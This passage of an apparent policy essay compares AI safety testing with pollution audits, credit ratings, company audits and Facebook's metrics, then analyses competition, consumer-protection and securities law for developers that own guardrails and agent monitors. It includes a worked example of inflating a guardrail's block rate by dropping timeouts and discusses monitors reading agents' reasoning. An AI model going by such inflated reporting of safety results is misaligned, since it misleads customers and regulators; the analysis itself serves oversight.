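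The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above. More honest AI tests might similarly have little effect on developers unless a bad result delayed a release or lost them customers.

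### Why the experiment cannot isolate each change

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat readings would have achieved alone. Testing every combination of four changes would have required 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to work poorly alone. Central payment would do little if plants still chose their auditors, just as pooled funding would do little if AI developers still chose their evaluators. If the regulator assigned auditors but the fee didn't cover the measurements, auditors would still have reason to skip them. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the results as before.

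The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The bonus therefore probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors could earn it.

The old system is more like AI developers hiring outside evaluators than a developer testing its own model, because the auditors did not own the plants. Repeat testing is the easiest part of the experiment to apply to both kinds of AI testing. It could work better for AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested, while pollution changes from day to day.

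However, AI evaluators do not yet have an equivalent of a pollution meter. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings was hard to explain away. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of confidence that an AI audit could provide in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They consider the top two levels unachievable with current methods and organisations, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the developer.

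### Credit ratings and the sale of other services

A credit rating agency grades how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. A better rating makes borrowing cheaper, so the borrower wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Agencies also sell borrowers other services, such as advice on managing risk.

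In 2010 India began requiring rating agencies to disclose which borrowers also bought other services from them. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018), Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, 473 of which had bought other services. Many companies had ratings from more than one agency, so Baghai and Becker could compare the ratings that the same company received in the same year from an agency that sold it other services and from agencies that did not. This removes most of the differences between companies that might otherwise explain the result.

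The agency that sold other services rated the company 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The gap was about one notch for companies close to an important threshold. Indian mutual funds, for example, may not buy debt rated below BBB−, so one notch can determine whether a company can borrow from them. The researchers advise caution about this larger figure because they used the ratings to select the companies.

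Companies that bought consulting from their rating agency defaulted more often over the following year than other companies with the same rating. The difference was about one percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 3.8% across the sample. If the agencies had given these clients higher ratings because the consultants had learned something reassuring about them, the clients should have defaulted no more often than the other companies. This evidence is less secure than the comparison of ratings because it compares different companies.

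The agencies already sold the other services through separate subsidiaries, with rules meant to keep commercial pressure away from the analysts. Evidently, neither these barriers nor disclosure removed the difference, though both may have reduced it. Baghai and Becker found no evidence that anyone had explicitly bought a rating.

Their study fits Accenture's position as Anthropic's evaluator better than it fits OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo. Accenture, like the Indian agencies, has other business that depends on good relations with the company it evaluates, whereas OpenAI sells the models that Promptfoo tests. If a modest side business can influence a grade, a company's main product could influence it more. However, the size of the effect on ratings cannot be used to estimate the effect on AI tests.

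### When more graders lower standards

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings of American corporate debt got worse as competition between rating agencies increased, although competition usually encourages companies to improve their products. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, began to expand. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because its growth varied between industries, Becker and Milbourn could compare industries where competition had increased a lot with those where it had increased less.

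Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn argue that competition made a good reputation less valuable to rating agencies. Suppose a lenient rating earns an agency $1 million now but has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the agency all its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, the expected cost of leniency is $1.5 million, more than the agency gains. If a rival takes half of the agency's future business, the expected cost falls to $750,000 and leniency becomes profitable.

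But a rival can also make exposure more likely. If the chance doubled to 20%, leniency would again be unprofitable. Extra AI testers could encourage or discourage leniency. They discourage it if they can test a model and publish the results without the developer's permission. If they all depend on the developer for their next contract, they may compete to be the easiest to work with.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the finding about Fitch in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They argued that unobserved differences between industries could affect both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and found no relationship between the two after allowing for those differences. But an international study, HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023), found that the global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. Becker and Milbourn themselves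 mention research in which a second agency's arrival improved the ratings of insurance companies. Together, these studies show that competition can lower standards, but they do not show that it usually does.

Becker and Milbourn doubted that borrowers were simply shopping for the most generous agency. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost all publicly sold American corporate bonds, even if the borrower refused to pay for the rating, and could work from published accounts. Shopping was easier with securities backed by bundles of mortgages or other loans, because the agencies needed private information from the seller, who could avoid a strict agency by withholding it.

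AI developers are in a similar position to those sellers because they decide who can examine a model before release. A public API lets outsiders test the finished product, as published accounts let agencies rate a company, but it does not give them training records or raw reasoning. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard audit terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

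### Company audits and consulting

Accounting firms check companies' published accounts and have also sold consulting to the companies they audit. As with credit ratings, the worry is that a firm may overlook a problem to protect its other sales. The evidence for this is less consistent for auditing than for credit ratings.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more nonaudit services from their auditors showed more signs of having adjusted their profits to meet expectations. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors that earned more from these services were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive.

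*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found that companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had to correct their published accounts less often. Companies that paid more for miscellaneous, unspecified services had to correct them more often. Tax work may have taught auditors things about the company that improved the audit, much as Promptfoo may gain from access to OpenAI's research.

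The disagreement may arise partly because a company normally has only one auditor. Baghai and Becker could compare two agencies' opinions of the same borrower, but researchers who study audits have to compare different companies. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be larger, more complicated or reorganising, any of which could affect their accounts. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a commentary by economists, judged that the limits America placed on auditors' other services after the Enron scandal seemed to be working so far, though the same law also introduced new oversight of auditors.

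Duflo and colleagues report that some psychologists have suggested auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this loss of impartiality need not be permanent, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An AI evaluator that works inside a developer for months might find it harder to stay impartial.

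### Facebook's overstated viewing times

Facebook sells advertising space and also tells advertisers how people respond to what appears there. In September 2016 it admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided total viewing time by the number of plays that lasted at least three seconds, instead of by the number of all plays.

Suppose 100 people start a video. Forty leave after one second and 60 watch for ten seconds, for a total of 640 seconds. The average is 6.4 seconds, but dividing the total by only the 60 who stayed gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. The advertising group Publicis told clients that the real overstatement was probably between 60% and 80%. An error of that size would mean that around two-fifths of plays ended within three seconds.

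Facebook said the mistake had not affected what it charged. It could still have affected what advertisers chose to buy, because the overstated viewing times made video on Facebook look more attractive than video elsewhere. Advertisers sued, alleging that Facebook had known about the problem for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to settle. Some of its other measurement errors had worked against it by making its videos look less successful.

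In February 2017 Facebook agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that accredits audience measurements. The council later accredited some of Facebook's counts of advertisements shown. In this kind of accreditation, auditors check how a company defines and calculates a particular figure, but the company still produces the figure.

AI safety tests are open to the same kind of error. Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks on its guardrail, which blocks 72, misses eight and fails to respond to the other 20 in time. The developer could report that the guardrail blocked 90% of attacks by leaving out the 20 timeouts, or 72% by including them. An outside body could catch this by checking how the developer defined the block rate and reviewing the test records, without designing its own test. It would also have to check the attacks themselves to find out whether they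 were too easy.

The Facebook case is the closest in structure to a developer evaluating its own model, because the same company sold the product and measured its performance. But it is a single case that became famous because the error was large, so it cannot show how often companies in this position overstate their results.

### Where AI differs

In pollution, credit rating and company audits, a regulator can replace a lenient grader without changing what is being graded. Gujarat, for example, could send a different auditor to the same plant. When a developer tests its own model, changing how it pays its testers doesn't remove its interest in selling the model, so an outside tester has to repeat or at least check the work. Microsoft is in a similar position because it sells security software for Windows, though the main dispute there has been over rivals' access.

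Errors in AI testing may also stay hidden for longer than errors in credit ratings. Agencies often rate a bond ten or 20 years before it is due, so investors can wait a long time to learn whether the rating was right. But a default is public, whereas a leak that a guardrail misses may never be discovered. Researchers would then have no equivalent of the default records that Baghai and Becker used, so deliberate rechecks matter more for AI than for ratings.

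Those rechecks would have to happen quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator examined. Otherwise, a developer that updates its model every month could keep advertising a good result that no longer describes what it sells.

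Buyers of AI safety tools often want strict results, and this is the difference most favourable to AI. A borrower gains from an undeserved AAA rating because investors bear the loss if it defaults, but the online shop that buys a guardrail bears much of the loss itself when the guardrail misses a leak. If shops can tell which tools are accurate, competition between toolmakers should raise standards. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that competition has helped among stock market analysts, whose work investors pay for indirectly and can check against events fairly soon.

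Credit rating agencies used to charge investors, but switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it easier for investors to share ratings without paying. A firm that sells reports on AI models could have the same problem, because one customer can pass a report to another. A guardrail is easier to charge for, because each business needs it to check its own traffic.

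Some buyers, however, do not want strict tests or guardrails. A shop loses sales when its guardrail blocks too many harmless requests, so it may accept more missed attacks in return for fewer complaints. A manager who has already chosen a model may want a test that approves it. A business that needs a certificate to satisfy an insurer, a court or its own customers is in much the same position as a borrower seeking a credit rating, because it chooses and pays the tester while someone else relies on the result.

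## What competition law says about self-preferencing, and whether it reaches AI safety tools

In the Gujarat experiment, plants had to accept the auditor the researchers assigned. Competition authorities do not usually have that kind of control over how a developer tests its models, but they can sometimes stop a powerful company from using one product to favour another. European courts have upheld such action in cases that resemble a developer favouring its own monitor. American courts are much less willing to make a company help its rivals. Under both systems, the hardest part of a safety-tool case would probably be proving that the developer has enough market power for the rules to apply.

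### Dominance and abuse

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act largely without worrying about how competitors and customers will respond. Courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more, but they found British Airways dominant with a share just under 40%, partly because its rivals were much smaller.

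A company may legally be dominant and drive out less efficient rivals with a better or cheaper product, which European courts call competition on the merits. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) explains that abuse normally means using methods other than competition on the merits that exclude or could exclude equally efficient rivals, or that hinder or could hinder their growth.

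The closest American rule is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. A plaintiff has to prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, not just by offering a better product. American courts usually expect a market share well above half. In the 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand considered 90% enough, doubted that 60% or 64% would be, and ruled out 33%.

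### Google's shopping results

Google runs a search engine and a service that compares prices from online shops. From 2008 it displayed its own shopping results in prominent illustrated boxes on its search pages. Rival comparison services could appear only as ordinary blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms tended to push down the page. Those algorithms did not apply to the boxes. In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google about €2.4 billion for this.

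The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld most of the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal in 2024. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-48/22 P* (2024), the Court of Justice's official summary, notes that a dominant company does not always break the law by treating its own products better. Google's conduct was unlawful because of the circumstances. Comparison services needed visitors to attract shops, and shops to attract visitors. People mostly looked at the first three to five results, and rivals could not make up for lost visitors by advertising elsewhere or building an app. The judges accepted that Google's service had grown because Google favored it, not on its merits.

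Google argued that its rivals were demanding access to a separate facility, the boxes. Under the 1998 *Bronner* ruling, a dominant company that built something for its own use has to share it only if a rival can't do business without it, refusing would probably eliminate all competition from that rival, and the company has no good reason to refuse. The judges replied that the boxes were part of the results page, which Google had already opened to rivals. Google had therefore offered access on unequal terms, so the stricter *Bronner* test did not apply.

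The Commission had to show that Google's conduct could harm competition, but not that it had put anyone out of business. Its main evidence was that visits from Google's search pages to almost all the rival services had fallen in each of the 13 countries concerned, while visits to Google's own service had risen. Google presented studies in which removing the boxes made little difference to rivals, but the judges found these insufficient because they left the demotions in place.

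Suppose a rival would get 1,000 visitors a day if Google neither demoted the rival's links nor displayed the boxes, 620 if Google only demoted the links, and 600 if it did both. Removing only the boxes would suggest a loss of 20 visitors a day, even though the two practices together had reduced the rival's traffic by 400.

The Commission had also argued that the boxes strengthened Google's position in general search, but the General Court found the evidence too vague and annulled that part of the decision.

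Google also objected that nobody had shown its rivals were as efficient as Google. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the Commission does not always have to prove this, and that market conditions would have prevented it from measuring the rivals' efficiency reliably. This weakens a defence AI developers might use, since an outside guardrail may perform worse only because it can't read the model's internal signals.

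### Android Auto

In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars in Italy. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security concerns and the resources needed to create a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

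The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app can survive without the platform. It can be enough that the dominant company built the platform for others to use and that access would make the app more attractive. JuicePass's continued growth did not rule out harm to competition, because the app might have grown faster with access. An independent toolmaker that is still winning customers could therefore have a case, although purely theoretical harm is not enough (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

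A company can justify refusing access if granting it would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. The lack of a template is not enough by itself. Without a valid justification, the company has to build the template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate fee. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) notes that the company has to prove its justification, and that technical difficulty or limited resources can excuse a delay. It adds that the judges did not go so far as to require dominant companies to create new versions of their products for outsiders.

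Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to large companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for particular services. The Commission can enforce the rules without proving that a gatekeeper is dominant or has harmed competition.

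Article 6(5) bans gatekeepers from favoring their own products and services over similar ones from other companies in rankings, and requires fair and transparent ranking conditions. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give outside services and devices free access to the same features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own products use. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them.

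The EU's Digital Markets Act covers only listed types of service, such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, and generative AI models are not a separate type. So although Article 6(7) looks well suited to a developer that gives its own monitor better access, a shop that runs an agent through a model's API probably couldn't rely on it unless the feature it needed belonged to a designated operating system or virtual assistant.

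The Commission has nevertheless applied the Act to AI through the services on the list. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google should give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Apple blamed the Act for delaying a new version of its Siri assistant in the EU, but the Commission rejected that explanation, as Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports.

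### Why American companies rarely have to help rivals

In the United States, even a monopolist can usually choose whom it does business with. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Telecommunications law required Verizon to let rival phone companies use its network. A customer of one rival alleged that Verizon had handled rivals' orders badly to discourage customers from leaving. The allegation resembles the worry that an AI developer could give competing toolmakers slow or unreliable service.

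The Supreme Court held that Verizon's alleged conduct did not violate the Sherman Act. The justices reasoned that forcing companies to share what they build can make them less willing to build it, that judges are poorly placed to set the price and terms, and that rivals that have to negotiate with one another might collude. A telecommunications regulator was already supervising Verizon, which made the justices even less inclined to intervene. No regulator currently has the same detailed control over access to AI models, but the other reasons would still apply.

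The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The rival's market share fell from about 20% to 11% over four years. The jury could conclude that the larger company had given up sales and customers' goodwill to weaken its rival. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said the case was at or near the limit of what the law forbids.

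A developer would come closest to *Aspen* if it had profitably sold full reasoning traces to outside monitors, then stopped when it launched its own monitor. Anthropic's change from full reasoning to summaries is a poor match because it affected customers generally, not just rival toolmakers.

### Built-in products and locked-in customers

American courts have been more willing to intervene when a company ties two products, selling one only to customers who also take the other. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court considered how Microsoft had built its web browser into Windows, which had more than 95% of the market for operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers.

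The judges were sceptical of claims that a change in a product's design harms competition, but they still found some of Microsoft's choices illegal. Microsoft had left its browser off the list of programs that users could remove and had mixed the browser's code with the operating system's, and it gave no good reason for either. Windows also sometimes opened Microsoft's browser when the user had chosen another, but Microsoft won on that point because it gave technical reasons that the government did not rebut.

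Courts had traditionally condemned many ties without weighing their benefits. For software built on a platform, the appeals court instead told the lower court to weigh the benefits against the harm, because integration can improve the product. The government then dropped its tying claim. A developer that builds a monitor into its agent platform could expect similar treatment, especially if customers can switch the monitor off.

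*Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992) is closer to the market for safety tools. Kodak sold and repaired copiers, and it restricted the supply of spare parts, which made it hard for independent repairers to compete. Kodak argued that it could not exploit its customers because anyone unhappy with its repair prices could buy a copier from one of its many competitors.

The Supreme Court allowed the case against Kodak to go to trial. A buyer might not be able to predict repair costs when choosing a copier, and could find it expensive to replace the machine later. Kodak could therefore have market power over parts and repairs even if it had none over copiers. A jury later found against Kodak.

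The model corresponds to the copier, the reasoning traces to the parts, and the independent monitor to the repairer. Many lower courts have since limited *Kodak* to companies that changed their policy after customers had bought the main product. A developer that openly restricted access to its traces from the start would therefore be in a stronger position than one that waited until businesses had built agents on its model.

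### Google's advertising tools

Google supplies software that publishers use to sell advertising space, software that advertisers use to buy it, and an exchange where the two sides trade. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange. It found, among other things, that Google's software for publishers gave Google's exchange advance notice of the best bid from rival exchanges.

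The case shows that a company can engage in self-preferencing by giving its own product better information. Suppose the best outside bid for an advertising space is $2.00 and a buyer on Google's exchange would pay up to $2.50. If the exchange has access to the outside bid, it can win with $2.01. A rival exchange that has to guess might offer too little and lose, or offer $2.40 and overpay. Similarly, a monitor that can read an agent's full reasoning has an advantage that a competitor without that access cannot overcome by working harder.

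In April 2025 the American judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' advertising software and advertising exchanges, and tied the two products together. The government failed to prove a third claim, about tools for advertisers. It asked the judge to make Google sell its exchange, while Google proposed changing how its products work with rivals'. Both sides gave closing arguments on the remedy in November 2025. The judge could find the tie illegal partly because Google had monopoly power, which a model developer with a 40% market share probably would not have.

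### Meta's WhatsApp rules

Meta, which owns WhatsApp and makes its own AI assistant, changed its terms in October 2025 to ban rivals' general-purpose assistants from the service that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. According to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), users could message assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke until January 2026. In March Meta let rivals return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who oversees EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

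On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, while its investigation continues. The Commission's preliminary view is that WhatsApp is dominant in messaging and that the fee had the same effect as the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it. Meta told the Associated Press that the order let some of the world's largest companies use a paid service for free (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

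The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it.

Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that abuse can be easier to prove when a company withdraws access than when it never gave it. The law firm still expects the final decision to depend on whether rival assistants need WhatsApp. That seems a stricter test than the one in *Android Auto*, where it was enough that access made the app more attractive. The appeal could therefore help settle how far that ruling extends.

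Steptoe adds that the Commission relied on ordinary competition law because none of the duties in the Digital Markets Act fitted the case. The Act's duty on messaging services helps rival messaging services, not AI assistants.

The order also shows that the Commission can act before a new market settles. It came less than eight months after Meta announced the ban, whereas the Google Shopping case took almost 14 years from the start of formal proceedings to the final judgment. But the Commission rarely uses this power, and judges can suspend an order. In 2001 they suspended one against the data company IMS Health, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

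### A developer with 40% of model sales

Suppose a developer has 40% of model sales. Its own monitor reads the agents' full reasoning and catches 90% of harmful actions. The developer gives rival monitors only summaries, and the best of them catches 80%. When researchers give that rival the full reasoning, it also catches 90%, so the developer's advantage comes from access rather than better software.

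An investigator would first define the market by asking whether customers would switch if the price rose by a small but lasting amount, often 5%. If the developer keeps 60 cents of every dollar after the direct costs of supplying the model, a 5% increase raises its profit only if it loses less than this share of its sales:

5 ÷ (5 + 60) = 7.7%

If a 5% price rise would lose the developer more than it gained, other companies' models belong in the same market. New customers can choose between several models, so the market for them would probably be broad. A business that has built an agent around one model might pay the extra 5% to avoid rebuilding the agent. If most of the developer's customers were in that position, an investigator might define a narrower market for the monitoring of agents that run on the developer's model. The developer would then control all supply of the full traces.

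In the broad market, a 40% share is borderline for dominance under EU law. The Commission's case would be stronger if the developer had held that share for years and no competitor had more than 10%. Google's share of search was very high and stable when the Commission found it dominant, and few people used more than one search engine. AI developers' shares have changed quickly, and many businesses use several models. In the United States, 40% would almost certainly be too low to prove monopoly power, so toolmakers would have to rely on the narrower market and *Kodak*.

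If the developer were dominant, the dispute in Europe might depend on whether it had refused access or given unequal access. The developer would say that it created the raw reasoning for its own use and never offered it to outsiders, so the strict *Bronner* test should apply. Toolmakers would reply that the developer had already opened its API to them and was giving its own monitor better terms. Google lost a similar argument about its boxes, but the developer's argument is stronger because Google's boxes appeared on a page that rivals already used, whereas no outsider in this example gets the raw reasoning.

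The difference in detection rates would help toolmakers show that the developer's conduct could harm competition. They would also need evidence that the difference mattered to customers, for example that they lost more contracts to monitor this developer's agents than to monitor other developers' agents. If the developer had also switched its monitor on by default, *Google Shopping* suggests comparing the actual market with one without either practice.

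*Trinko* makes it difficult for American toolmakers to bring a complaint about unequal access. They might instead argue that the arrangement is a tie, because customers can benefit from the full traces only if they use the developer's monitor. To succeed, they would have to show that the traces and the monitor are separate products and that the developer has market power over the traces. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that a 30% market share was too small to prove such power. A court would also weigh any benefits of integrating the two products.

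The developer's best justification for giving rival toolmakers only summaries of its model's reasoning is probably that the raw text would help competitors copy the model. In Europe, it would have to prove that this risk was real and that giving only summaries was a proportionate response. Its argument would be weak if its own monitor showed the raw reasoning to customers, who could then pass it on, but stronger if the monitor kept the text inside the developer's systems and showed only alerts. In the United States, once the developer gave a credible reason, the toolmakers would have to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

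European toolmakers would therefore have a plausible case if they could prove that the AI developer was dominant, while American toolmakers would probably lose unless customers were locked in. Ramzanali and Rajan claim that no current law stops OpenAI from favouring a company it invests in. That is nearly right for the United States but too broad for Europe.

### Small acquisitions

A developer could also gain control of safety tools by buying their makers. The EU's main test requires companies to notify the Commission of a merger if their combined worldwide revenue exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each earn more than €250 million in the EU. Most specialist toolmakers are far too small to meet this test. The Commission used to accept some smaller cases that national authorities referred to it, but in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that those authorities could not refer mergers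 they had no power to review themselves.

Some national authorities can still review small deals, and since a 2023 ruling they can also challenge a completed purchase as an abuse of dominance. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital companies, however small, but this does not automatically give the Commission the power to block them. In the United States, companies generally do not have to report deals worth less than $133.9 million, the 2026 threshold. The authorities can still challenge a smaller deal, even after it closes, if it may substantially lessen competition. A company of Promptfoo's size could easily fall below these limits.

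Hiring a startup's team instead of buying the company does not always avoid merger review. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection in 2024, the British competition authority treated the hiring as a merger, then cleared it.

Even if an authority reviewed such a deal, a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, could fail to reflect the loss of independence. The index is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If ten testing firms each have 10% of the market, it is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Suppose five AI developers that do not sell testing tools each buy one of these firms. The market still has ten suppliers with 10% each, so the index stays at 1,000, although only five suppliers remain independent of AI developers.

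An authority could look beyond the index and ask whether each developer would have the ability and incentive to make its new tool worse at testing rivals' models, or to give other tools worse access to its own models. It could also treat independence as part of a test's quality, but it would need evidence that customers valued independence. It might still find each acquisition harmless because many other testers remained.

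### What other laws could do about lenient grading

Competition law largely does not address a developer that grades its own model too leniently, because doing so may mislead customers but does not necessarily exclude a rival. A company with 2% of the market could mislead customers in the same way.

American consumer protection law is a better fit than competition law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It does not have to prove market power or intent to deceive. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general text. A developer that claimed, without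 good evidence, that its guardrail blocked 98% of attacks could face a similar complaint.

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which could show whether the companies' private test results matched their public claims. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation does not mean that either company broke the law, and the reports do not suggest that it concerns rival toolmakers' access.

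However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can order the company to stop and penalise it if it disobeys. It would also struggle to act against a developer that used an easy safety test but described it accurately.

California's SB 53 is more direct. It forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, with penalties of up to $1 million for large developers. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This protects honest mistakes, but may also protect a developer whose tests were unintentionally weak.

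Under the main American securities anti-fraud rule, a company can be liable for misleading investors with a half-truth, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone is not enough. A failure rate based only on a developer's most favourable sets of tests could be a half-truth if investors would take it for the overall result. Publishing no figure would usually not break the rule. Investors would also have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the statement mattered to them.

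The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has filed one. Once a registration statement takes effect, investors can sue over a material error without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A statement that a model's risk is "low" is partly an opinion, and an honest opinion is not unlawful just because it proves wrong. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. So a developer might be liable if it called its model's risk low without disclosing that its tests were too weak to support the claim. Only investors could recover losses this way, so a shop whose guardrail had missed a leak would have to rely on its contract or consumer protection law.

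## Separating the sale of models from the supply of safety tools

Separating the sale of AI models from the supply of safety tools is meant to remove the conflict of interest before anyone acts on it, whereas fines and lawsuits come afterward. The strictest form of separation would do the most to prevent exclusion, but a much narrower rule limiting what a developer may use as evidence would do more to reduce lenient grading and would cost less.

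### Four degrees of separation

A separate-ownership rule would bar any company from both selling access to frontier models and supplying safety tools to other businesses. OpenAI would have to sell Promptfoo, and Google would have to sell Model Armor or withdraw it. The rule would also have to cover parent companies and large shareholdings, because a developer could otherwise own a toolmaker indirectly. Developers could still test their own models before release. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, proposed in the US Congress in 2021, would have applied a similar rule to the largest online platforms, but it did not become law.

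A developer could keep its safety-tools business as a separate unit within the company. A rule would forbid the people who sell models from managing the unit, setting its staff's pay or seeing its customers' test data. The unit would also keep its own accounts, so that outsiders could see whether model sales were subsidising it.

A ban on self-evidence would stop a developer from offering its own tool's results as proof that its own model complied with a law or safety standard. The developer could still build, use and sell any safety tool. For example, OpenAI could sell Promptfoo to a bank to test any model, but it could not give a regulator Promptfoo's results for GPT-6.2 Astra as proof of compliance.

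Finally, a developer can voluntarily transfer a tool to an outside body, as Anthropic did with Petri. Unless the transfer agreement forbids it, the developer can immediately start building a replacement.

### What American auditors may not sell to their clients

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Act forbids an accounting firm to provide these services to a public company while auditing it:

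- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources work
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal work and other expert services unrelated to the audit

The board that oversees auditors can add to the list. Tax work remains legal if the company's audit committee approves it in advance.

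The US Securities and Exchange Commission restricts the services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, based on three principles: an auditor should not check its own work, act as the client's management or act as the client's advocate. Applied to AI, the first principle would bar an evaluator from testing a guardrail it had built for the developer.

The regulator also forbids most direct business relationships between auditors and clients, except when the auditor buys the client's products as an ordinary customer. Such a rule might allow Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code, but probably not its joint business group with Anthropic.

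The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets a firm audit one company and sell consulting to another. A similar rule for AI would be less disruptive than forcing evaluators to give up all their other work, which matters because evaluators are scarce. But it would not address developers testing their own models. Public companies already had to hire an outside auditor before the Act restricted what else that auditor could sell them. The ban on self-evidence would introduce that more basic requirement for AI.

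Companies bought much less consulting from their own auditors after the Act. It is harder to tell whether this improved audits, because research is divided on whether consulting had harmed them, and because the Act also introduced new oversight.

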